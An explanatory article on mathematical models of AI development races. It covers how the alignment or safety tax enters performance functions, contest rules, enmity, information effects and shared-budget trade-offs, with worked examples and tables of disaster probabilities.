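# How AI Race Models Represent the Cost of Safety

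## What is an AI race model, and where does the cost of safety enter it?

An AI race model is a mathematical description of developers, which may be companies or states, that compete to build a powerful AI system first and must decide how much care to take as they do. Researchers use these models to study the worry that a developer can gain ground by taking less care, that its rivals will respond by doing the same, and that the resulting system will be more dangerous than any of them wanted. The capability, money or time a developer gives up to make a system safe is called the alignment tax, or safety tax. How much damage this tax does in a race depends on its size and on where the modeller puts it in the equations.

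### Teams, capability and care

Take two teams, A and B. One may have more chips, the other better researchers. Modellers compress all such advantages into a single number, the team's capability $c$: its ability to build the system before any cost of safety comes off. Let A have a capability of 1.5 and B a capability of 1.2. (These numbers, and the arithmetic with them below, are illustrations and come from no published model.)

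Each team then chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1, the probability that its system causes no disaster if it wins. At $s = 1$ the team takes every precaution, and at $s = 0$ it takes none. The team's performance $p$ is what remains of its capability $c$ after the loss due to safety, and it determines the odds of winning. The formula for $p$ in terms of $c$ and $s$ is called the performance function. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) used the simplest one, $p = c - s$. To vary the loss, a modeller can write $p = c - ts$ instead, where the tax size $t$ is the performance lost per unit of safety. With $t = 1$ and both teams at $s = 0.5$, A performs at 1.0 and B at 0.7.

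### From performance to winning

A contest rule turns the teams' performances into each team's probability of winning, $q$. Armstrong and colleagues let the highest performance win for certain:

$$q_A = 1 \ \text{ if } p_A > p_B, \qquad q_A = 0 \ \text{ if } p_A < p_B.$$

Under this rule, A wins the example. It would still be certain to win at a safety level of 0.79, where its performance is 0.71, but a small increase in safety to 0.81 would lower its performance to 0.69 and make it certain to lose.

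The alternative is a probabilistic rule, under which better performance only improves the odds. It comes in two versions. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give each team a chance equal to its share of total performance:

$$q_A = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}.$$

The other version, the logistic or logit rule, looks at the gap between the teams:

$$q_A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(p_A - p_B)}}.$$

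The parameter $k$ measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the probability of winning. At $k = 0$, each side is equally likely to win. As $k$ grows without limit, the rule approaches the winner-for-certain rule. How much a given loss of performance lowers the chance of winning depends heavily on the rule and on $k$. Suppose A raises its safety level from 0.5 to 0.9 while B stays at 0.5, so that A's lead of 0.3 becomes a deficit of 0.1. A's chance of winning falls from 59% to 46% under the share rule. Under the logit rule, it falls from 57% to 48% if $k = 1$, and from 95% to 27% if $k = 10$.

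*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses the logit rule for two states that either pause ($s = 1$) or race ($s = 0.85$), with an uncertainty parameter $\sigma = 1/k$. By this formula, racing against an equally capable rival who pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82% when $\sigma = 0.1$, but only to about 68% when $\sigma = 0.2$.

Decisiveness can also measure how much a lead in time improves a lab's odds. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses arrival dates instead of performance in the logit rule. In his baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize with probability 55%, compared with one third if all three were level. Halving decisiveness lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, and doubling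 it raises the probability to 81%. These figures are outputs of a scenario. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the baseline decisiveness so that the racing labs would spend half their compute on research. He did not estimate how decisive the real contest is, but the exercise shows that the probability of catastrophe can depend heavily on a parameter that is easy to overlook.

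If both teams gained 10 units of performance, A's chance of winning would stay the same under the logit rule, which depends only on the gap between the teams, but would drop from 59% to 51% under the share rule. The share rule also fails when performance is negative, which happens under $p = c - s$ when a weak team chooses a lot of safety. The logit rule is therefore a better fit for models that subtract safety from capability.

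### What the teams stand to win and lose

Winning brings a prize, but only if no disaster follows. Armstrong and colleagues set the value of a safe victory at 1 and the value of a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, a team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity: how bad a rival's safe victory is for it, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If only the winner's system can cause the disaster, team A's expected payoff is

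$$U_A = q_A s_A + (1 - q_A)\, s_B\, (1 - e).$$

The first term is the chance that A wins safely. The second is the chance that B wins safely, multiplied by what that outcome is worth to A.

The stakes differ in other models. In Gan's model, every lab that survives keeps a basic value and the winner also collects a commercial prize. Roussel and colleagues give the loser of a safe race $1 - W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage, and count a disaster as a loss of $C$, which may exceed the value of winning. This last feature is a smaller departure from Armstrong and colleagues than they suggest, because adding $C$ to every payoff and dividing by $1 + C$ gives the older payoffs, with enmity $e = W/(1 + C)$, and changes no team's choices. (The rescaling is original to this discussion.) Greater dread of disaster therefore has the same effect on choices as lower enmity. For example, in a winner-takes-all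 race ($W = 1$), a state that considers disaster as bad as victory is good ($C = 1$) has an enmity of one half.

The last part is equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. Modellers look for equilibria because a team's promise to be careful is unreliable if the team would gain by breaking it. Suppose that enmity is 0.5 in the example and that the team with the higher performance is certain to win. With both teams at a safety level of 0.5, A wins and has an expected payoff of 0.5. This is not an equilibrium, because A could raise its safety to 0.79, still win, and get 0.79. But then B, whose payoff from losing would be about 0.40, could cut its own safety to 0.48, win, and get 0.48. A would then have a reason to change its safety level again, and the modeller has to find the levels at which these changes stop.

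### The origin of the "tax"

According to the blog post *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularized the term "alignment tax", but the underlying idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an earlier writer on AI risk. The usual citation is Christiano's talk *Current Work in AI Alignment*, which Jensen and colleagues date to 2019 and the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry dates to April 2020. That entry also lists a 2017 piece by Yudkowsky whose title is about added development time, so at least one early version of the idea was about delay.

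According to the EA Forum's summary, Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to get developers to pay it, by persuading them individually or helping groups coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by advancing the kinds of algorithm that people already know how to align or making other algorithms easier to align. In a race model, paying the tax means choosing a higher $s$ at a given $t$, and reducing it means lowering $t$. A lower $t$ does not necessarily make the race safer, because teams may respond by changing how much risk they take.

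LessWrong's *alignment tax* entry counts developer time, extra compute and worse performance as possible costs, not only money. It also describes two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, and with a maximal tax, aligning the system destroys all its performance. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, divided the costs into three kinds. A performance tax makes the aligned model worse at some task, a development tax is the effort and expense of aligning it, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay before it is ready. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly divides competitiveness into performance, cost and date.

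### Where the cost can enter

These kinds of cost correspond fairly well to different places in a race model.

Some models treat safety as a direct subtraction from capability, $c$, so a team that adds safety builds a less capable system than it could have built. Armstrong and colleagues do this, and so do Roussel and colleagues, who describe safety as a tax on capability. The formula gives the amount of performance lost per unit of safety but not the cause of the loss.

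In some models, safety and capability draw on the same limited budget of staff, chips or money, so whatever goes to safety cannot go to capability. If team A has 100 units of compute and uses 30 for safety, its performance is whatever the other 70 can produce. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The cost of safety then depends on how much capability the diverted resources would have produced, and a team with a larger budget can put more into both.

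Some models represent the cost of safety as lost time. The careful team builds the same system, but later. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe developers advance at speed 1 and unsafe ones advance faster. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), each of two firms can pick any speed from zero (a pause) to one (a full race) at every moment, while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. Unlike a subtraction, a delay can give safety research time to catch up.

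**Paid in money.** A team may also pay for safety out of its profits without building anything worse or later. *To regulate or not* includes such a charge next to the loss of speed. Han, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, show the two costs side by side in a single table of payoffs. Two teams share a market worth $b$ per round in proportion to their speeds. A safe team moves at speed 1 and pays a money cost $m$; an unsafe team moves at speed $v > 1$ and pays nothing. When a safe team meets an unsafe one, their payoffs for the round are

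$$\text{safe: } \frac{b}{v + 1} - m, \qquad \text{unsafe: } \frac{vb}{v + 1}.$$

With $b = 4$ (again an illustration), two careless teams would get 2 each. If safety costs only money, with $m = 1$ and $v = 1$, the careful team gets 1 and its rival still gets 2. If safety only slows the careful team, with $m = 0$ and $v = 1.5$, the careful team gets 1.6 and its rival gets 2.4. The careful team loses less in the second case, but the 0.4 it loses goes to its rival.

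A money cost therefore affects the race differently. It does not reduce performance, so it does not change anyone's odds of winning. It can still discourage care, and Leike points out that high development costs would do so even without competition. But a government could refund a money cost in full, whereas a refund would not restore a lost lead. The distinction holds only while the team has cash to spare, because a money cost becomes a budget cost once paying for safety forces the team to buy fewer chips.

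Some models mix the forms. Jensen and colleagues let each developer buy compute at a market price and divide it between safety and performance. A developer can therefore add safety without giving up performance by buying more compute and paying for it out of profit. In their model, higher performance can also make a given level of safety harder to reach. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) is closer to the pure money form, since its developers invest separately in performance and safety and bear the cost of both.

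### Whose failure causes the disaster

Modellers choose what safety costs. They also choose whose carelessness causes the disaster and who suffers from it, and they can combine this choice freely with the first. Readers easily confuse the two because both affect how tempting it is to cut corners.

In the two-team example, safety is subtracted from capability and the team with the higher performance always wins. If both teams have a safety level of 0.5, the probability of disaster is 50% when only the winner's system can fail. It is $1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 75\%$ when either team's system can cause the disaster, independently of the other. If A raises its safety to 0.9, the cost of safety is the same under both rules, and A loses the race. Under the winner-only rule, the probability of disaster stays at 50%, because B wins and its safety hasn't changed. Under the any-team rule, the probability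 falls from 75% to 55%, because A's system can still cause a disaster but is now less likely to.

A third possibility is private disaster, in which a careless company ruins only itself. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces an earlier game designed by Domingos and Han, in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development over an average of about nine rounds. The more often a company chooses unsafe development, the more likely it is to lose all its earnings, including the prize, at the end. Whether it loses them has no effect on its rival's earnings, so each company bears all the risk it creates. When disaster is shared, as in Gan's model with $N$ labs, each lab counts only $1/N$ of the danger that its own speed adds, and the rest falls on the other labs.

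| Model | What safety costs | Whose failure counts | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Capability | The winner's | Everyone |
| Jensen and colleagues | Purchased compute | Any team's, or the winner's (two versions) | Everyone |
| Gan | Time | Any lab's | Every lab |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Time | The current leader's | Both firms |
| *Humans Are More Diverse* | Speed and round-by-round earnings | Each company's own | That company alone |

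The leader's version is used in models that track a race over time. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the danger likewise depends only on the more advanced firm, however close behind the other is. The winner-only version suits models in which the race ends once someone wins, and it relies on that assumption. Roussel and colleagues concede that a loser might go on to build its own system, in which case the loser's safety would matter too.

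Jensen and colleagues hold the cost of safety fixed and change only the rule for who can cause a disaster. They ask which of two developers a government should subsidise when one believes safety is far harder to achieve than the other does. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the more worried developer is better for safety whenever the disagreement is large enough, but this is not always true if either developer can cause one. They checked this by computer over many parameter values but did not prove it.

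## What happens when safety is subtracted from capability?

When safety is subtracted from capability, adding 0.1 to a team's safety level $s$ lowers its performance by 0.1, however capable the team is. Armstrong and colleagues built a complete race model on this rule in a 2013 technical report, which appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. In their model, each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$ that is a random number between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, with every value equally likely and independent of the other teams' capabilities. As before, the team with the highest $c - s$ wins, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Every team has the same enmity $e$ towards every other.

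How much safety the teams choose depends on whose capability they know. Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for teams that know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

### When nobody knows any capability

A team might not know its own capability, and Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position. Researchers knew how much money and talent they had, but not how hard the problem was or which route would solve it, so they could not tell how far their resources would take them.

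Teams in this position have no reason to choose differently from each other, so in the symmetric equilibrium they all pick the same $s$ and each wins with probability $1/n$. To find $s$, suppose one team lowers its safety level by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Its performance rises by $\varepsilon$, so it now also wins when its best rival would have been ahead by less than $\varepsilon$. The team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, so wherever the best rival stands, the probability that the team would have been less than $\varepsilon$ behind is $\varepsilon/\mu$. The team's chance of winning therefore rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, no matter how many rivals it has.

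Winning is worth $s$ and losing is worth $s(1-e)$, a difference of $se$. The expected gain from the cut is therefore

$$\varepsilon \cdot \frac{se}{\mu}.$$

The cut also has a cost. With probability $1/n$ the team would have won anyway, and in that case it has added $\varepsilon$ to the chance of disaster for nothing. The expected loss is $\varepsilon/n$. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

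$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

If $\mu/(en)$ is more than 1, the teams choose full safety and there is no disaster. Otherwise the probability of disaster is $1 - \mu/(en)$.

With two teams, $e = 1$ and $\mu = 1$, each team chooses a safety level of 1/2 and the probability of disaster is 1/2. With five teams, the safety level falls to 1/5 and the probability of disaster rises to 4/5. The derivation shows that extra rivals increase the danger because they make each team less likely to win anyway, and so less likely to bear the consequences of cutting safety, while the benefit of the cut stays the same.

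### When each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its own capability can adjust its safety to it, so the equilibrium is now a function $s(c)$ rather than a single number. Strong teams choose more safety because they can give up some performance and still compete. The teams' performances are therefore closer together than their capabilities, so a team that cuts safety overtakes more potential rivals.

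Let $s'(c)$ be the slope of the function, the extra safety a team chooses per unit of extra capability. A team with capability $c$ wins if all its rivals have less, which has probability $(c/\mu)^{n-1}$. Cutting safety by $\varepsilon$ lets it perform like a team whose capability is higher by $\varepsilon/(1 - s'(c))$. Setting the gain equal to the loss, as before, gives

$$s\,e\,(n-1) = c\,\bigl(1 - s'(c)\bigr), \qquad \text{with the solution} \qquad s(c) = \frac{c}{e(n-1)+1},$$

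again with a ceiling of 1. For two teams with $e = 1$, the safety level is half the team's capability. Performance is the other half, so performances spread over a range only half as wide as $\mu$, and a small cut overtakes twice as many potential rivals as it would if everyone chose the same safety.

The most capable team always wins in this equilibrium. Averaging over its possible capabilities gives a probability of disaster of

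$$1 - \frac{n\mu}{(n+1)\,(e(n-1)+1)} \quad \text{if } \mu < e(n-1)+1, \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{(e(n-1)+1)^n}{(n+1)\,\mu^n} \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

With two teams and $e = \mu = 1$, the higher of two random capabilities between 0 and 1 averages 2/3. The winner's safety level averages half of that, or 1/3, so the probability of disaster is 2/3.

### When every team knows every capability

Here only the lead matters. Write $\Delta$ for the gap in capability between the best team, A, and the second-best, B. Suppose A chooses the safety level $s_A$. If B accepts defeat, it gets $s_A(1-e)$. If B wants to win, it has to make up the gap by taking less care, which means a safety level just under $s_A - \Delta$, and that is also what winning would then be worth to it. B prefers to overtake if

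$$s_A - \Delta > s_A(1-e), \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad s_A > \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

A can therefore raise its safety to $\Delta/e$ and no further. If the lead is larger than the enmity, A can afford full safety.

Take the earlier race between A, with a capability of 1.5, and B, with 1.2, at an enmity of 0.5. The lead is 0.3, so A settles at a safety level of 0.6. B settles at 0.3, both perform at 0.9, and the tie goes to A. If A added any safety it would lose. B gets 0.3 from losing and could get no more than 0.3 from winning, so it has no reason to cut further. (This solution is an original calculation from the model.)

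Enmity is in the denominator because it determines how much danger B would accept to win. At $e = 1$, B considers A's victory as bad as a disaster and would drop every precaution to prevent it. To stay ahead even then, A can sacrifice only as much capability for safety as its lead over B. At $e = 0.5$, B gives up sooner, and A can sacrifice twice its lead.

The trailing team takes less care than the leader in this equilibrium, and some behavioural evidence supports that pattern. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants found unsafe choices attractive when those choices offered a chance to recover from a disadvantage. This result is only suggestive because it comes from exploratory analyses.

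The average lead among $n$ random capabilities is $\mu/(n+1)$. If $\mu$ is smaller than $e$, the leader can never afford full safety, and the probability of disaster is

$$1 - \frac{\mu}{e(n+1)}.$$

For a larger $\mu$, some leads are bigger than the leader needs for full safety. The excess adds no safety, so the formula includes a correction of $(\mu - e)^{n+1} / \bigl(e(n+1)\mu^n\bigr)$. With two teams and $e = \mu = 1$, the average lead is 1/3 and the probability of disaster is 2/3, the same as when each team knows only its own capability.

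### Why information can raise the danger

The table applies the formulas to several races. The percentages are original calculations.

| Teams | Enmity $e$ | $\mu$ | Disaster if nobody knows | Disaster if each knows its own | Disaster if all know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
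| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, teams not knowing where they stand in the race is never worse than their knowing. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a case where people would be better off not knowing something true. A team that doesn't know its position has to choose one safety level for every situation it might be in, and in most of those situations a small cut in safety wouldn't change who wins. When teams can see that they are nearly level, a small cut decides the race, so both have a reason to make it.

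Public knowledge can be safer or more dangerous than private knowledge, depending on enmity and $\mu$. At an enmity of 1, the two are equally dangerous when $\mu$ is at most 1, and public knowledge is more dangerous above that. At an enmity of 0.5, public knowledge is safer when $\mu$ is small and more dangerous when it is large. Armstrong and colleagues explain the large-$\mu$ case by comparing when risk-taking teams can win. With private knowledge, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. The probability of that shrinks like $1/\mu^n$. With public knowledge, a strong leader also takes risks if one rival is close behind, and the probability of a close rival shrinks only like $1/\mu$.

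The same reasoning produces an exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger. When each team knows only its own capability and $\mu$ is large, adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. By the formula above, at $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 5$, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%. At $\mu = 1$, it raises the probability from 56% to 72%.

This does not make a general case for secrecy, because each team in the model chooses once and cannot react to what its rivals do. Knowing about a rival then only helps a team decide how far to cut safety, so secrecy removes a reason to cut corners. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms observe and respond to each other's moves, and find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. Secrecy keeps a firm from noticing that its rival has broken off a mutual slowdown,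 and the longer the rival can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before the firm responds. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh also find that less timely information leads firms to push the technology further.

### What µ measures

The quantity $\mu$ depends on the size of the safety tax as well as on capability. Under $p = c - s$, a team that drops all its precautions gains exactly one unit of performance. The model therefore measures capability in units of that gain, and $\mu$ is the largest possible difference in capability divided by the gain. If $\mu = 5$, a team with a large lead can take every precaution and still win, whereas if $\mu = 0.1$, the most reckless team nearly always beats a careful one.

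To see the tax explicitly, write performance as $c - ts$ and let capability run from 0 to $M$. Dividing every team's performance by $t$ leaves the order of finish unchanged and turns the formula back into $c - s$, with

$$\mu = \frac{M}{t}.$$

Doubling the tax has the same effect as halving $\mu$. This rescaling is original to this discussion. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and no information, lowering $\mu$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of disaster from 50% to 75%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) similarly interprets $\mu$ as the difficulty of developing the technology relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

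A higher $\mu$ lowers the probability of disaster in all three information cases, until that probability reaches zero. A wider spread of capability and a form of safety that takes away less capability are therefore interchangeable in the model, although in practice they would call for very different policies. Armstrong and colleagues describe $\mu$ as largely a property of the technology. They can suggest only steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage, which means looking for a technology with a low safety tax.

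They see more room to change enmity, by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Bova and colleagues study one way of doing so, a windfall clause, under which developers promise in advance to donate a share of any enormous profits to good causes. The promise narrows the gap between winning and losing, because the donated share does the same good whoever wins. If the winner donates a share $\tau$, and $e_w$ is how bad a donation is compared with keeping the money, on the same scale from 0 to 1 as enmity, then the teams behave as if their enmity were

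$$e \cdot \frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau e_w}.$$

In the race between A and B, a promise to donate half the prize with $e_w = 0.25$ would cut the effective enmity from 0.5 to 0.29. (The example is original.) A's lead of 0.3 is then large enough for full safety, and A's expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.875 even after the donation. Bova and colleagues find that the gain often outweighs the money given up. With two firms, $\mu = 2$ and $e = 0.5$, both would rather have a clause that gives away the entire prize than no clause, provided $e_w$ is no more than about 0.4. The result depends heavily on the $\Delta/e$ formula, in which safety responds very strongly to enmity, and it requires the firms to believe that the winner will pay.

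### When the better performance only improves the odds

In the abstract of the 2016 version, Armstrong and colleagues said their practical lessons would apply only if the results held in more realistic models. Research involves luck, so their most doubtful assumption is that the team with the highest performance always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the subtraction but replaces this assumption with the logit rule for two states, in which $k$ measures decisiveness.

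The argument about a small cut in safety still works, but the cut now buys less. Consider two equally capable teams that know they are equal. Under the logit rule, a cut of $\varepsilon$ raises a team's chance of winning from one half by $k\varepsilon/4$. That is worth $se \cdot k\varepsilon/4$ to the team and costs it $\varepsilon/2$ in added risk. The two balance at

$$s = \frac{2}{ke},$$

with the usual ceiling of 1. (This formula is an original calculation for the special case of equal teams. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the general case has no such simple solution.) At an enmity of 0.9, equal teams choose a safety level of 0.74 if $k = 3$ and 0.37 if $k = 6$. In the winner-for-certain limit they choose none at all.

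For unequal teams, the equilibrium has to be found by computer. These are original calculations for A and B, with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 and an enmity of 0.5:

| Decisiveness $k$ | A's safety | B's safety | A's chance of winning | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 65% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 76% | 41% |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 86% | 50% |
| No limit | 0.60 | 0.30 | 100% | 40% |

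Most of the danger appears between $k = 5$ and $k = 10$. It then falls somewhat at very high decisiveness, because A, the more careful team, wins more reliably. Emery-Xu and colleagues see the same mild decline in their public-information simulations once $k$ passes about 20. They prove that risk always rises with decisiveness when teams know nothing or know only their own capability, unless the risk is zero. For public information, they prove only that risk is higher in the limit where the winner is certain than when decisiveness is close to zero.

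Their work also strengthens one part of the older model. Under the winner-for-certain rule, $\Delta/e$ is not the only equilibrium. In the example, safety levels of 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B also form an equilibrium, although B would regret winning at such a low level. (This counterexample is original to this report.) Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that the probabilistic version has exactly one equilibrium at every positive level of decisiveness, and that the leader's safety approaches $\Delta/e$ as decisiveness grows.

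### When public information becomes safer

In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, learning a rival's capability has two opposite effects. Teams that discover they are far apart compete less, and teams that discover they are close cut safety sharply. The severity of the second effect depends on how decisive a small lead is. Close rivals abandon almost all their precautions if a small lead guarantees victory, but they have little to gain from cutting safety if it barely improves their odds. In that case, the benefit of discouraging teams that are far behind outweighs the harm.

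Safety responds less to a fall in decisiveness when information is private. The danger in that case comes from teams that know they are weak and take risks in case their rival is weak too, and making the contest depend more on luck changes their calculation only gradually. Emery-Xu and colleagues show this by fixing one state's capability at 0.5 and varying the other's. When they lower decisiveness from the limit to 5, the winner's expected safety rises quickly under public information, even for equal teams, and much more slowly under private information.

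In their main simulation, with $\mu = 1.44$ and an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information when $k$ is below 6 and more dangerous when $k$ is above 6. Having no information is at least as safe as private information throughout. These numbers deserve some caution because, by the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, 1.44 is the value of $\mu$ at which public and private information become equally dangerous as $k$ grows without limit, at about 49% each, when enmity is 0.9. The gap that opens above $k = 6$ must therefore close again. With a larger $\mu$, public information would remain more dangerous in the limit, and with a smaller $\mu$ it would be safer. (These are original calculations. The condition printed in the article puts the threshold at about 2.8, which is higher than necessary.) High decisiveness makes public information more dangerous than private information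 only if capability also varies enough relative to the cost of safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness about capabilities should reduce risk early in a field, when nobody knows what will work, because it discourages weak teams from gambling. Secrecy may be safer near the end of the race, when the path is clear. They also warn that hype can itself be harmful, since states that wrongly believe progress is rapid and certain will cut safety as if the race were decisive.

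They support this with historical examples. They describe the American missile build-up of the late 1950s as a race under private information. The United States hurried because it believed it was far behind the Soviet Union. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Their example of close rivals under public information is the Space Race. The United States launched its first satellite four months after Sputnik. Their example for decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939–1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk and American spending was climbing. The first test later went ahead even though the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

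These cases show that the mechanism is plausible, but they don't test it. Nobody measured decisiveness or a safety level in any of them, and open publication is evidence more about secrecy than about care. Wartime urgency could equally explain the change between 1940 and 1942. Roussel and colleagues reach the compatible result that halving decisiveness makes a pause rational under a wider range of conditions. But their model uses the same logit rule, so the agreement is not independent evidence about real races.

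### When the loser's safety matters too

So far only the winner's system could cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this by making overall safety a weighted average of the two teams' choices,

$$\hat{s} = \gamma\, s_{\text{winner}} + (1-\gamma)\, s_{\text{loser}},$$

where $\gamma$ runs from 1, the original model, down to 0.5, where both teams count equally. One might expect teams to be more careful when their precautions count even in defeat. The opposite happens. When nobody knows any capability, each team multiplies its earlier safety level by

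$$\gamma + (1-\gamma)(1-e),$$

which is below 1 whenever $\gamma$ is, provided there is any enmity. With $e = 0.9$, $\mu = 1.44$ and the better performance certain to win, moving from $\gamma = 1$ to $\gamma = 0.5$ lowers each team's safety level from 0.80 to 0.44, and the probability of disaster rises from 20% to 56%. (The formula is theirs and the example is original.)

This happens because safety has become a public good, which benefits everyone no matter who provides it. A winner used to get the whole benefit of its own precautions. Now its safety depends partly on its rival, and part of the benefit of its own precautions comes only if the rival wins, an outcome it values less. Those precautions still reduce its performance as much as before. But when information is private and enmity is below its maximum, weak teams become more careful, because they expect to lose and their precautions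 now protect the rival's victory, which has some value to them. The greatest risks then come from moderately strong teams, which are more likely to win.

For public information, Emery-Xu and colleagues rely on simulations at $k = 5$ and $k = 10$, where risk again rises as the loser's share grows. High decisiveness and a large share for the loser also reinforce each other, and together they can bring a race close to maximum danger even when enmity is low. A further extension lets states differ in how much they fear a disaster. A state that fears it less takes more risks, and its more cautious rival responds by cutting its own safety.

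All these extensions keep a linear trade-off, in which each unit of safety reduces performance by the same amount. Emery-Xu and colleagues called this assumption restrictive in their August 2023 draft. They pointed to earlier work by Trager and others in which the trade-off can be curved. In that work, states choose more safety the more concave the trade-off is, meaning that the first precautions reduce performance a little and the last ones reduce it a lot.

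## What happens when safety and capability are paid from one budget?

When safety and capability share one budget, the cost of safety depends on what the diverted people, chips or money would have achieved in capability work, so it can change as a team becomes safer. In models that subtract safety from capability, each unit of safety reduces capability by the same amount.

### A fixed budget

Take $n$ teams with equal budgets. Each gives a share $x$ of its budget to safety and spends the rest on capability, which yields

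$$s = x^a, \qquad p = (1-x)^b.$$

The exponents $a$ and $b$ describe how safety and performance grow with spending. At $a = 1$, half the budget buys a safety level of 0.5. At $a = 1/2$, it buys 0.71, because the first precautions are cheap and the last ones are expensive. Each team's chance of winning is its share of total performance, only the winner's system can cause a disaster, and $e$ is enmity as before. (This model, its formula and the numbers below are original calculations and come from no published source.)

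To find the equilibrium, suppose every team has chosen the same $x$ and one of them moves a small share $\varepsilon$ from safety to capability. Its performance rises by a fraction $b\varepsilon/(1-x)$. Its own performance is part of the total, so its chance of winning rises by only $(n-1)/n$ of that fraction. The chance was $1/n$ to begin with, and winning is worth $se$ more than losing, so the expected gain is

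$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{b\varepsilon}{1-x}\cdot se.$$

The move also lowers the team's safety level by a fraction $a\varepsilon/x$. This matters only if the team wins, so the expected loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot s\cdot\frac{a\varepsilon}{x}.$$

In equilibrium the two are equal, which gives

$$x = \frac{a}{a + e\,b\,\frac{n-1}{n}}.$$

With $a = b = e = 1$, two teams each spend 2/3 of their budget on safety, and the probability of disaster is 1/3. As the number of teams grows, the share spent on safety falls towards 1/2 but never below it. If $a = 1/2$, two teams each spend half their budget on safety, but the probability of disaster is lower, at 29%, because the money buys more safety. The exponent $b$ and enmity appear only as a product, so doubling $b$ has the same effect as doubling enmity. With a higher $b$, a given lead in capability spending gives a team a better chance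 of winning.

The table compares this race with Armstrong and colleagues' subtraction model when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, with $\mu = 1$ and enmity set to 1.

| Teams | Share of budget for safety | Disaster if only the winner can fail | Disaster if any team can fail | Disaster under subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 56% | 50% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% | 78% | 67% |
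| 5 | 56% | 44% | 95% | 80% |
| 10 | 53% | 47% | 99.8% | 90% |
| No limit | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

If only the winner can fail, extra teams do limited damage in the budget race because of the contest rule, not the budget. With $a = b = 1$, performance is $1 - s$, which is the subtraction formula for a team with a capability of 1. When the best performance wins for certain and nobody knows any capability, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. Under the share rule, the increase is proportional to the chance the team already had, so extra rivals reduce the temptation to cut safety as well as the reason not to.

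A fixed budget offers no protection if the bigger spender is certain to win. The 2018 forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* describes two teams with equal resources in that position. Each gains by spending slightly more on capability than its rival, because a tiny loss of safety turns certain defeat into certain victory. The post then replaces the jump with smooth odds and derives a general test. A team should move funds from safety to capability only if

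$$\frac{\text{proportional fall in its safety}}{\text{proportional rise in its chance of winning}} < \text{proportional loss if the rival wins instead}.$$

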